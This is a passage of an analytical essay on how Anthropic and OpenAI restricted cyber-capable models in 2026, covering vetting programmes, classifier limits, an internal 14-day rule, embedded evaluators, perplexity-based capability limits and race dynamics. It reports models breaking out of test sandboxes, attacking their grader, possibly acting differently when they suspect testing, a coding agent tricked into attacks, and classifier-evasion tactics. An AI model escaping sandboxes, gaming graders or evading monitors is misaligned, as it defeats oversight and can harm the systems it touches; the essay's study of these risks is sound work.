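It is also less clear what Anthropic is still reserving. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in which Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known flaws, while Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3%. But Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) notes that the two models are about equal on Anthropic's other cyber tests. Anyone can use Opus 5.5 with safeguards, and can use the model underneath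 Mythos 5.2 by choosing Fable 5.2. So since June, Anthropic has mainly reserved permission to use its models without some of the classifiers.

Anthropic restricts advanced biology abilities in the same way. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a separate verification programme through which life scientists can apply for the abilities that Fable blocks. Anthropic has good reason to block them, because its June tests found that Mythos-class models could predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's shell better than specialised protein models could. Scientists use such viruses to deliver gene therapy, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

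### GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI rates its models under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating the discovery and use of important flaws. It is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development, when only its own staff and machines use the model.

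*Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not rule out in August that Astra was Critical, and that on 1 September it gave Astra that rating, a first for an OpenAI model. Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected organisations, and it planned to extend the release to paying ChatGPT customers within days. Anthropic's April description of Mythos Preview comes close to OpenAI's definition of Critical, so the two companies faced roughly the same level of danger five months apart. Anthropic held back the whole model, while OpenAI sold Astra but made the public version refuse advanced cyber requests.

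OpenAI gives the reserved functions to members of its Daybreak programme. It introduced two tiers in August, as Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Daybreak Blue offers general models for defensive work such as code review and responding to attacks. Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI has trained specially for cybersecurity, including for developing exploits. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports that both tiers require identity checks, account security and legal attestations that the customer's work is authorised. OpenAI also monitors what members do and restricts what they may use the models for.

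According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* (2026), OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests such as combining several exploits or getting around a login. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol model completed 1.5% for ordinary users and 2% for Blue members, while the more permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% for Red members. Blue membership therefore made almost no difference for these requests, though it may still help with everyday defence, which the test did not measure.

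On 5 November OpenAI gave Red members a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* describes it as staying within the scope researchers set. It beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which draws on reports by CyberScoop and TechCrunch. This slightly favours specialised tools, since OpenAI can reserve its best hacking model without withholding its best general one. However, OpenAI built the earlier GPT-5.6-Cyber from a general model, and GPT-6 Cyber is unlikely to be narrow in Drexler's sense.

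Its published results are ambiguous in the same way as Glasswing's. OpenAI told reporters that GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser. CyberScoop described exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, all since patched, whereas TechCrunch described 948 "potential issues" for which the model prepared patches. A potential issue may be harmless, and the maintainers may reject a prepared patch. The work cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 for each Linux issue if all of it was spent on Linux. A well-funded attacker could afford the same search, so it matters a good deal who gets the model first.

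OpenAI's approach gives the public immediate access to harmless uses, from medicine to office work. Anthropic's customers had to wait two months for these, at some cost to the company. But OpenAI's approach relies on refusals and monitoring from the first day, and in April Anthropic did not yet trust its own safeguards enough for a public release. Only about 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, so nobody else could have exploited a failure of its safeguards.

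### How well a company can check purpose

These systems check applicants' identities fairly well but are poor at checking what they intend to do with the access. To get Defense Access, an individual gives Anthropic an identity document and perhaps a live photograph, describes the work and accepts the terms. This would deter many criminals, who don't want to give their names. A dishonest person with a clean record and a believable story could probably still get access.

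Red Team Access is stricter. A testing firm needs independent evidence, such as professional accreditation or public credit for reporting a flaw. Smaller firms can offer a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about their services and a redacted report or client reference. Organisations must also run background checks and use phishing-resistant logins. These requirements provide good evidence that a firm does real security work, but little about what an individual employee will do. On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access covers every user in the organisation, including those who do no security work.

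Classifiers examine the request itself, which may not reveal its purpose. A request to confirm that a flaw is exploitable looks identical whether it comes from the software's owner or a thief, and a model can't check in person whether the test was authorised. Mediasat reports that in August hackers got the Cursor coding agent to treat a break-in as a simulation, then used it to attack seven companies.

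Classifiers also have trouble because malicious users are rare. Let m be the share of cyber requests that are malicious, c the share of those that a classifier blocks, and f the share of harmless requests that it blocks by mistake. The share of blocked requests that are malicious is

mc / (mc + (1 − m)f)

Suppose, as an invented example, that one request in 10,000 is malicious, and that the classifier blocks 99% of malicious requests and 2% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 malicious ones and about 20,000 harmless ones, so only about one blocked request in 200 would be malicious. This example illustrates why strong safeguards annoy so many honest users, and why a block is weak evidence of bad intent. Anthropic reports about 60% fewer cyber blocks with Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor. If the share of harmless requests blocked fell by that much, about one blocked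 request in 80 would be malicious.

An attacker can also keep trying: by the exposure formula, a 1% chance of getting through on each attempt becomes a 63% chance of getting through at least once in a hundred independent attempts. The attacker may also divide a job into steps that each look harmless. A company needs records of past requests to detect either tactic, and since June Anthropic has kept all traffic to Mythos-class models for 30 days. People can then look for patterns and cut off an account, though perhaps only after the damage is done.

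In the October version of its verification rules, Anthropic lets organisations already exempt from data retention use the programme without any data being kept. These organisations may have good reasons, such as protecting their own secrets, but nobody at Anthropic can later review what they asked. The company plans a system that would let eligible organisations store the records on infrastructure they control. That would be better than having no records, provided that Anthropic can inspect them when it needs to.

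Selling a product that does only one job is more promising. A verified firm may use Mythos to test a client's systems if its own staff operate the model and the client sees only finished work. Claude Security similarly lets Enterprise customers outside the programme use Mythos 5.2 to scan code and track repairs. Anthropic has less need to guess what customers intend, because the product limits what they can do. This doesn't remove the dual-use problem entirely, because someone could scan an open-source program to find flaws in everybody else's copy, but they would need other tools to turn a flaw into a working attack.

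Vetting customers does not stop a model from causing harm on its own. Business Standard reports that OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model with reduced refusals when the models broke into Hugging Face. Members of the reserved tiers also get models with fewer refusals, so a customer with an honest purpose could still cause harm. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of the incident and requires the model to check in more often during high-risk work. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox, where most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The drop may overstate the improvement, because Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were in a test more often than other recent Claude models did,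 and they may behave differently when they see no sign of one.

### Who was left out

For the first two months, a defender's chances depended on whether Anthropic had chosen to give it access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations privately lobbied the company during that time. A security team at a large American bank was in a much better position than a volunteer maintaining a small but widely used program.

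The 11 named partners were all headquartered in the United States, although the flaws affected computers worldwide. The Financial Times reported in June that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had since received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Ten days after Project Glasswing expanded, the export controls showed foreign users that Washington could cut them off from the newest model within hours. When Mythos 5 became available again, US organisations got it first.

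Anthropic replies that it intends to extend the programme much further abroad and is working with the US government to approve more organisations. Its rules also mention the risk that a foreign government could force a customer to hand over access. That concern is sensible, but an ally might make the same complaint about a programme whose highest tier requires a US government review. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over such work, but as of December it was still making the decisions itself.

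Maintainers of open-source software could apply for access from the start, through a separate programme. Since October they have also been able to apply for Defense Access as individuals. In August Anthropic added a $35 million fund of credits for open-source developers, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. But credits pay for computing, and a volunteer who receives hundreds of reports mainly lacks time. Anthropic has acknowledged this and says it is looking for ways to make reports easier to sort and to get more people reviewing and fixing flaws.

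Some researchers approved to use Daybreak Blue think its limits put them at a disadvantage, according to The Vanguard USA's summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Attackers can strip the safeguards from open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to run. The complaint is strongest where those models are already good enough for the attack, because a restriction then hinders only people who obey it. Where a reserved model is much better, the restriction still denies attackers something useful. OpenAI recommends Blue as the starting point for most defenders and offers the Red tier to those with more advanced needs.

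### The suspicion of marketing

Withholding a model is also good publicity, because the company tells potential customers that nothing else is as powerful. OpenAI held back its GPT-2 language model in 2019 for fear of misuse, and it turned out to be harmless. In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator Zvi accepts the comparison but thinks OpenAI's fear was vague, whereas Mythos Preview would have given any paying customer undiscovered ways to break into almost all important software.

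The repaired flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux support him, since their maintainers had no reason to fix problems that didn't exist. Help Net Security also quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, as saying that his team worked with Anthropic all year to harden Firefox with successive Claude models, and that each round left fewer and subtler bugs. Marketing alone also seems unlikely to explain why Anthropic would offer $100 million in free use and turn away most buyers.

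But most of the evidence on how dangerous these models are comes from the companies that sell them. Anthropic designed the test on which Mythos 5.2 beat Opus 5.5, and the security firm that praised its bug-finding is unnamed. The quick release of Fable 5 could reflect rapid progress on safeguards, or it could mean that Anthropic overstated the danger in April. The hashes the company published that month offer a partial check. As Anthropic discloses each flaw, outsiders can confirm that the company knew about it in April and judge how serious it was.

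## Reserving the newest models for safety research inside the laboratory

Besides its verification rules for customers, Anthropic has a 14-day rule that limits how the company itself uses its newest models. Amodei announced it on 30 November 2026, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Until two weeks after a model that advances the frontier finishes training, researchers may use it for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable.

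### What the rule allows

According to Revistaeyn.com's *Anthropic pone un límite al uso de IA* (2026), the exemption starts only once Anthropic considers the new model safe to use internally. Staff can then run safety tests on it and check whether it behaves within the intended limits. Anthropic can presumably keep using older models for capability research in the meantime, because the rule covers only the new one.

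The exemption covers both studying the new model and using it as a researcher on other safety problems. Studying the new model is necessary because nobody can learn how a model behaves without running it. Using it as a researcher is less clearly necessary, because an older and better understood model could often do that work. The rule apparently doesn't require anyone to try an older model first, so Anthropic may end up giving some of its most sensitive work to the model it understands least.

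### Why Amodei wants to slow the loop

Anthropic had described the danger in June, in *When AI builds itself* (2026). By then, its engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as they had averaged from 2021 to 2025. Full recursive self-improvement would go further, with AI systems building their own successors. Anthropic thinks this could bring great benefits but might also make people more likely to lose control of AI systems. One reason is that a flaw in one model could pass to the next before anyone noticed.

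Amodei accepts AI as a research assistant but opposes letting it build its successor alone. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, quotes him as calling this "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". He thinks current models can't do it yet but may be able to soon. He compares a waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away.

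A waiting period of w days limits how fast such a chain can go. If each model must wait before it helps with the next, a chain of models that build one another can produce at most

365 / w

generations a year. That is 26 generations with a wait of 14 days, about six with 60 days and about four with 90. No company produces 26 generations of frontier models a year, so Anthropic's rule barely affects the present pace. It would matter if AI cut the time needed to build a successor from months to days.

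Today the rule also delays research by less than two weeks. Suppose the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast as it is with the old one. In 14 days with the old model, researchers would do work that would have taken a little over nine days with the new one, so they would lose less than five days. METR's measurement of faster progress at Anthropic isn't enough to determine how large this effect is in practice, because METR is uncertain how much of the acceleration comes from AI assistance.

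The rule's wording also leaves some leeway. Anthropic decides whether a model advances the frontier, and several small improvements might add up to a large one without any of them counting as an advance. The period the rule sets starts when training ends, but developers can use an unfinished version of a model before then. A law would need to cover both cases.

### The proposed law and the delayed training run

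Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days for any model much more capable than its predecessors. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and there would be narrow exceptions for safety work. According to Diario TI, the law he has in mind would apply only to frontier companies. They would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. The law would therefore address harm that occurs inside a company, as in the Hugging Face break-in, and that rules on released products would miss.

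Anthropic has also postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model. The run will start in January 2027 instead of November, or later if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei says the company wants to protect the model's weights better and improve alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others, including some who led work on capabilities, will follow. The Straits Times reports that the company has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

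Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, and has delayed the full internal deployment of one model. But after 14 days, the 14-day rule does not stop Anthropic from using a model to help build an even more capable one, even if it considers the first too risky to release. Whether that is reasonable depends on the reason for the hold. If Anthropic is worried about misuse by customers, internal research may be fairly safe. If it is worried about the model's own behaviour, internal research may be the most dangerous use of all.

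Anthropic presents all these measures as experiments and could end any of them. The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to begin. It also notes that Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors. It takes this as evidence that the company did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 still came out on 9 November.

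The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, thinks the proposed law would favour established companies and give officials a kill switch without any plan for controlling those officials. Casar, the co-sponsor of the American ban, thinks slowing down is not enough, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Le Pogam's objection applies to nearly any regulator with the power to stop a product. Casar's is harder to answer, because a waiting period only delays a dangerous successor unless researchers use the time to make it safer.

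### AI labour for AI safety

The idea that AI should help with safety before it helps with capabilities is older than the rule. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about the risk of AI systems seeking power, set it out in *AI for AI safety* (2025). He describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up AI development, which produces still more capable AI. In the other, people use AI that they can safely use to help make more capable AI safe, then use that AI to help with the next step. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to stay ahead of the capabilities loop or help people restrain it.

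He uses "safety" to cover more than alignment research. AI labour could also help people measure how dangerous a system is and hold development back when it is too dangerous, for example by improving ways to verify compliance with an agreement. He also includes cyber defence, so Glasswing is an example of the same strategy.

The plan depends on what Carlsmith calls a sweet spot, a period when AI is capable enough to improve safety a great deal but not yet capable enough to overpower people if it tried. A waiting period could make the sweet spot last longer. But it may still be too short to use, and there may be none at all if AI becomes good at building successors before it becomes good at safety research. Even if it lasts long enough, companies may not assign enough of their AI labour to safety.

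Carlsmith takes seriously the objection that people may be unable to judge the research that AI gives them. An AI with bad aims might also deliberately do poor safety work while doing excellent work on capabilities. A fault planted in a monitoring tool could remain hidden until the tool was needed. Scher and colleagues rejected an exemption for safety research in their treaty for similar reasons. Carlsmith answers, roughly, that the AI need not be fully trustworthy if people can check its work and limit what else it can do. That seems right for work that people can check easily, but much safety research is harder to check.

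### How much AI can help

Some problems in safety research do come with a score. One of them is how to train a strong model when its supervisors know less than it does. Researchers can imitate the situation by letting a weak model label the training examples for a strong one. Suppose that the weak model answers 60% of test questions correctly. The strong model reaches 80% if it learns from correct labels, and 75% if it learns from the weak model's labels. The method has then recovered

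(75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 75%

of the gap. A group of agents could try hundreds of methods in a few days and keep those with the highest scores. They could also find ways to raise the score without solving the problem, and agents in the Hugging Face incident did attack the program that graded them. A method that works on a small test might fail on a frontier model too, so people would still have to repeat the best results in new settings.

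Other problems, such as deciding which dangers to test for, have no score. The evidence on these is discouraging so far, since METR's attempt to have models design evaluations failed. The 18,000 security repairs are poor evidence either way, because Amodei credits them to the extra staff the delay freed for this work.

The leaders of the two companies draw different conclusions. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He thinks researchers can learn an almost endless amount from current models about what can go wrong, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring but doubts it will help enough. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he expects many rapid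 advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He also expects current methods of auditing alignment to work less well as models get better at recognizing when someone is testing or training them.

If Pachocki is right, an exemption for safety research will not keep the two loops in balance, and developers will also need limits on capability. The exemption could still be worth having, because two weeks of AI labour on security and testing costs a company little and might catch an obvious flaw.

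### Where safety research ends

Using the new model to patch the servers that hold a model's weights can bring forward the training of its successor, even though this work is among the clearest cases for exemption and contributes nothing to the next model's training. Anthropic postponed its next training run partly to improve that security, so the faster the new model finishes the repairs, the sooner the company can begin the run.

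Monitoring tools are harder to classify. Suppose the new model writes a program that reads coding agents' logs and flags any agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug. Most people would call this safety work, but if the company penalizes flagged behavior during training, the next model will be a better programmer as well as more honest. Even without those penalties, a good monitor lets staff leave agents running overnight, which speeds up every kind of research.

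The same is true of more reliable training. A model sometimes learns to cheat because the program that scores its answers contains a mistake. Correcting the mistake removes that cause of cheating and stops the developer from using computation to train worthless behaviour. A change that only makes training runs crash less often is much harder to justify under the exemption, though a manager could stretch the exemption by arguing that stable training produces more predictable models.

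The subject of the research is therefore a poor guide, and a rule about where the results go might work better. Anthropic could let a new model work on any safety problem but keep the code and data it produces out of its successor's training until the wait was over. An outsider could check this from records without judging anyone's motives. The rule would delay some safety improvements, since a correction to a faulty scoring program, for example, would also have to wait.

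Under a 14-day rule, the exact line between safety work and capability work matters little, because a team that passed off one as the other would gain at most two weeks. Under a 90-day law it could gain three months, so the definition of safety work would need to be much stricter.

### What embedded evaluators can see

Amodei proposes checking on AI companies through embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. In his September essay, he wrote that they would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Bank regulators similarly station supervisors inside large banks.

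METR was the first to get this access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026), six METR employees have office space and company hardware, and can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* says Anthropic fears leaks about the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it intends to share such details when the stakes justify it. The six are bound by confidentiality agreements, and METR staff on other projects with Anthropic can't see their work.

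Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may complain in public about a redaction without revealing what it hides. Other evaluators get less. Anthropic has three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
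| Second | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can redact |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Much the same as the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

These terms are better than the ones the companies first wanted. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. But the companies still choose their own reviewers, and redactions can still remove a great deal, as they did from METR's assessment of Anthropic's research. Zvi, writing about Amodei's second essay, calls the promise of embedded evaluators excellent but thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully kept it, largely because both have intellectual property to protect.

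To check the 14-day rule, an evaluator would want to know when training ended, which jobs the new model ran and what happened to the code it wrote. Most of this could be found in computer logs, and six people could probably check a sample of it. Judging whether a particular job was safety work is harder, and evaluators who aren't given the model's architecture may be unable to tell whether a change to its training makes it safer, more capable or both.

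Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a frontier laboratory. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* (2026), he compares them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks and predicts that they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He is probably right about a general audit, but a rule that specifies a date and a model is narrower and among the easier commitments to verify.

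### OpenAI's limit relative to people

OpenAI has proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". It argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and as people became more capable. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

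The first threshold would depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing, because OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they improve. Developers now rely partly on chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers and look for signs of bad behaviour. Pachocki, writing on 22 November, suggests as an example that developers should not pass the first threshold until they have a successor to these monitors.

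OpenAI's plan would limit capability itself, because no participating company would build the more capable model until the safeguards existed. Anthropic would build the model but restrict its use for a time. Amodei also wants the law to set capability thresholds, but he has not proposed measuring capability by perplexity.

### How perplexity works

OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Let p₁ to pₙ be the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Then

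log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Suppose that a model reads three tokens and had given them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The negative logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39, so the perplexity is 4. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

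*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of what developers do to a model only draws out abilities it gained by learning to predict a very large body of data. Pachocki concludes that progress in prediction is the best guide to progress in AI. He published some of OpenAI's scores as a first step. The perplexities and probabilities in the table follow from those scores if he uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

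| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4, which could usefully reason step by step |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | About 50% | New abilities that nobody can yet name |

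Small changes in the score accompany large changes in ability. Pachocki admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. This is a reason for caution before the 0.70 mark, but it also means that a threshold can't be matched to a known danger. He doesn't propose a first limit or a date.

### Whether perplexity can carry a limit

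Mint's *Explained* (2026) quotes four weaknesses of perplexity that Pachocki lists himself. Developers test on different texts and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about. It doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because part of any text is unpredictable.

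Log-perplexity is hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the word "unhappy" a probability of 0.25. One treats it as a single token and has a log-perplexity of 1.39. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of 0.5, and has a log-perplexity of 0.69. Their predictions are equally good, but the second looks much better because log-perplexity is averaged per token. Measuring the loss per character would fix this, but developers would still have to choose which text to use. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) notes that OpenAI's figures come from its internal codebase, which its rivals can't test on. A common limit would need a shared text that no developer had trained on, kept by somebody they all trusted.

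The omission of later training is more serious. Zvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's perplexity scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all the company's progress in that time came from later training and the move to reasoning models. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's score would therefore have permitted most of the progress of the next three years. Such a limit would also give developers a strong reason to focus on improvements that perplexity doesn't measure.

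The thresholds are hard to space because the floor is unknown. If the lowest possible log-perplexity on some text were 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error, and a further fall to 0.65 would remove half of what remained. Equally spaced thresholds would then allow larger and larger jumps in ability, as Pachocki warns.

Other researchers are divided. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* (2026), people at Google DeepMind object that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it tested on a small amount of text. But Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity a natural metric for limits. One of her colleagues, speaking personally, prefers it to a compute threshold because much recent progress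 comes from using computation more efficiently. The compute thresholds in MAGIC and the draft treaty weaken as algorithms improve. Perplexity avoids this problem because a model that predicts text better gets a lower score however little computation it took to train.

Perplexity is less suited to OpenAI's other aim, which is to set a limit relative to people. For years, language models have predicted the next token better than people, even models that could do little else well, so a human score would be useless as a reference point. OpenAI also wants to use other evaluations, and the comparison with people would have to come from those.

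A limit of this kind also has no obvious exemption for safety research. If nobody may build a model beyond the first threshold, people and the models below it must develop the new monitors. Carlsmith's sweet spot would have to lie below the threshold. If the models there proved too weak for the work, developers would have to either wait for people to finish it or let a more capable model help before anyone could monitor that model.

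## Competitive pressure against restraint

A developer that reserves its best model for vaccines or safety research gives up sales and slows its own research, and a rival may overtake it in the meantime. If the rival then releases an equally dangerous model without limits, the developer's restraint will have delayed the danger only briefly. So whether developers can keep reserving AI for necessary tasks depends partly on what their competitors do.

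### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe the problem as a game in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which chance determines, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

c − s

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Precautions slow a team down, so a weaker team can win by taking fewer of them. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

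There are n teams. A success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and when µ is small, a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety.

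Suppose two developers know each other's capabilities, 0.9 for the leader and 0.7 for the follower. The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader chooses s, the follower gets about s − 0.2 by overtaking and s(1 − e) by letting the leader win. It stays behind as long as

s − 0.2 ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ 0.2 / e

The leader can therefore afford only as much safety as its lead divided by the enmity.

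| Enmity | Highest safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |

Doubling the lead has the same effect as halving the enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues also average over all the capabilities that the teams might have. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
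|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More enmity between teams always makes a disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

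Less intuitively, teams may take more risks when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by gambling, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead. Teams without this information have neither reason, so public leaderboards and reports on how fast a company is progressing could make a race more dangerous. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can also prevent the trust that an agreement needs, and nobody can verify a promise of restraint without learning something about the other side's work.

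The model is deliberately crude, with one race, one winner, and safety work that always slows developers down. Real developers release AI models every few months, can change course after an accident, and may attract customers or staff by being careful. Amodei relies on that last possibility in his idea of a "race to the top". He says that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies soon take an interest in it. He admits that a leading company also accelerates the whole field.

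### When waiting is stable

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, argues in a later essay on restraining AI development that people too readily treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But if rushing is dangerous enough, a country may prefer to wait as long as its rival also waits.

He imagines two countries that could build superintelligence. One of them thinks the risk of extinction is 50% if it gets there first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. To turn this into a full game, suppose that the country values its own victory at 1, its rival's at 0.5, a shared future at 0.75 and extinction at 0, and that each country has an even chance of coming first if both rush. The country's expected scores are then:

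| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country waits | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Country rushes | 0.50 | 0.35 |

A country does best by matching its rival's choice to wait or rush. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. With these numbers, the country should wait if it thinks there is at least a 46% chance that its rival will. Inspections such as those in MIRI's draft treaty could make it more confident that the rival will wait. Carlsmith warns that announcing that a rival is bound to cheat can be self-fulfilling, because it gives the rival a reason to rush.

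The result changes if the country thinks its own project carries only a 10% risk. Rushing alone would then score 0.90, while waiting would score at most 0.75 even if it removed all the danger, so no promise from the rival could make waiting the better choice. Rushing alone also scores higher if the country hates its rival enough to see the rival's victory as no better than extinction. It would then value a shared future at 0.5, so waiting together would score 0.45 and rushing alone 0.50.

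Disagreement about the danger may therefore be a bigger obstacle than distrust. A government that thinks superintelligence is safe will change its mind only if it sees evidence of the risk. This is one reason incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face matter politically.

Without an agreement, a single developer that is ahead can still use its lead to work on safety without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". It can also drop out of the race and let others pass it. It could still publish safety research, but the companies that kept racing would pose the same danger as before.

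### Pauses and retreats in 2026

In February Anthropic removed a promise to stop development on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the leader's position in the race model, where the size of a team's lead limits how many safety precautions it can take without falling behind. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the change in a list of criticisms of Anthropic that Zvi discusses. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

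In June the company offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", since at least one rival would always refuse. A conditional promise is a reasonable opening move in a stag hunt, but it does little unless somebody organises the others and checks that they comply.

Anthropic did hold back Mythos unilaterally. In his October reply to Calvin, which Zvi reproduces, Amodei wrote that the company had Mythos-class models in February but did not release one generally until June, and that it probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. He also said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by about six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, with "real commercial consequences".

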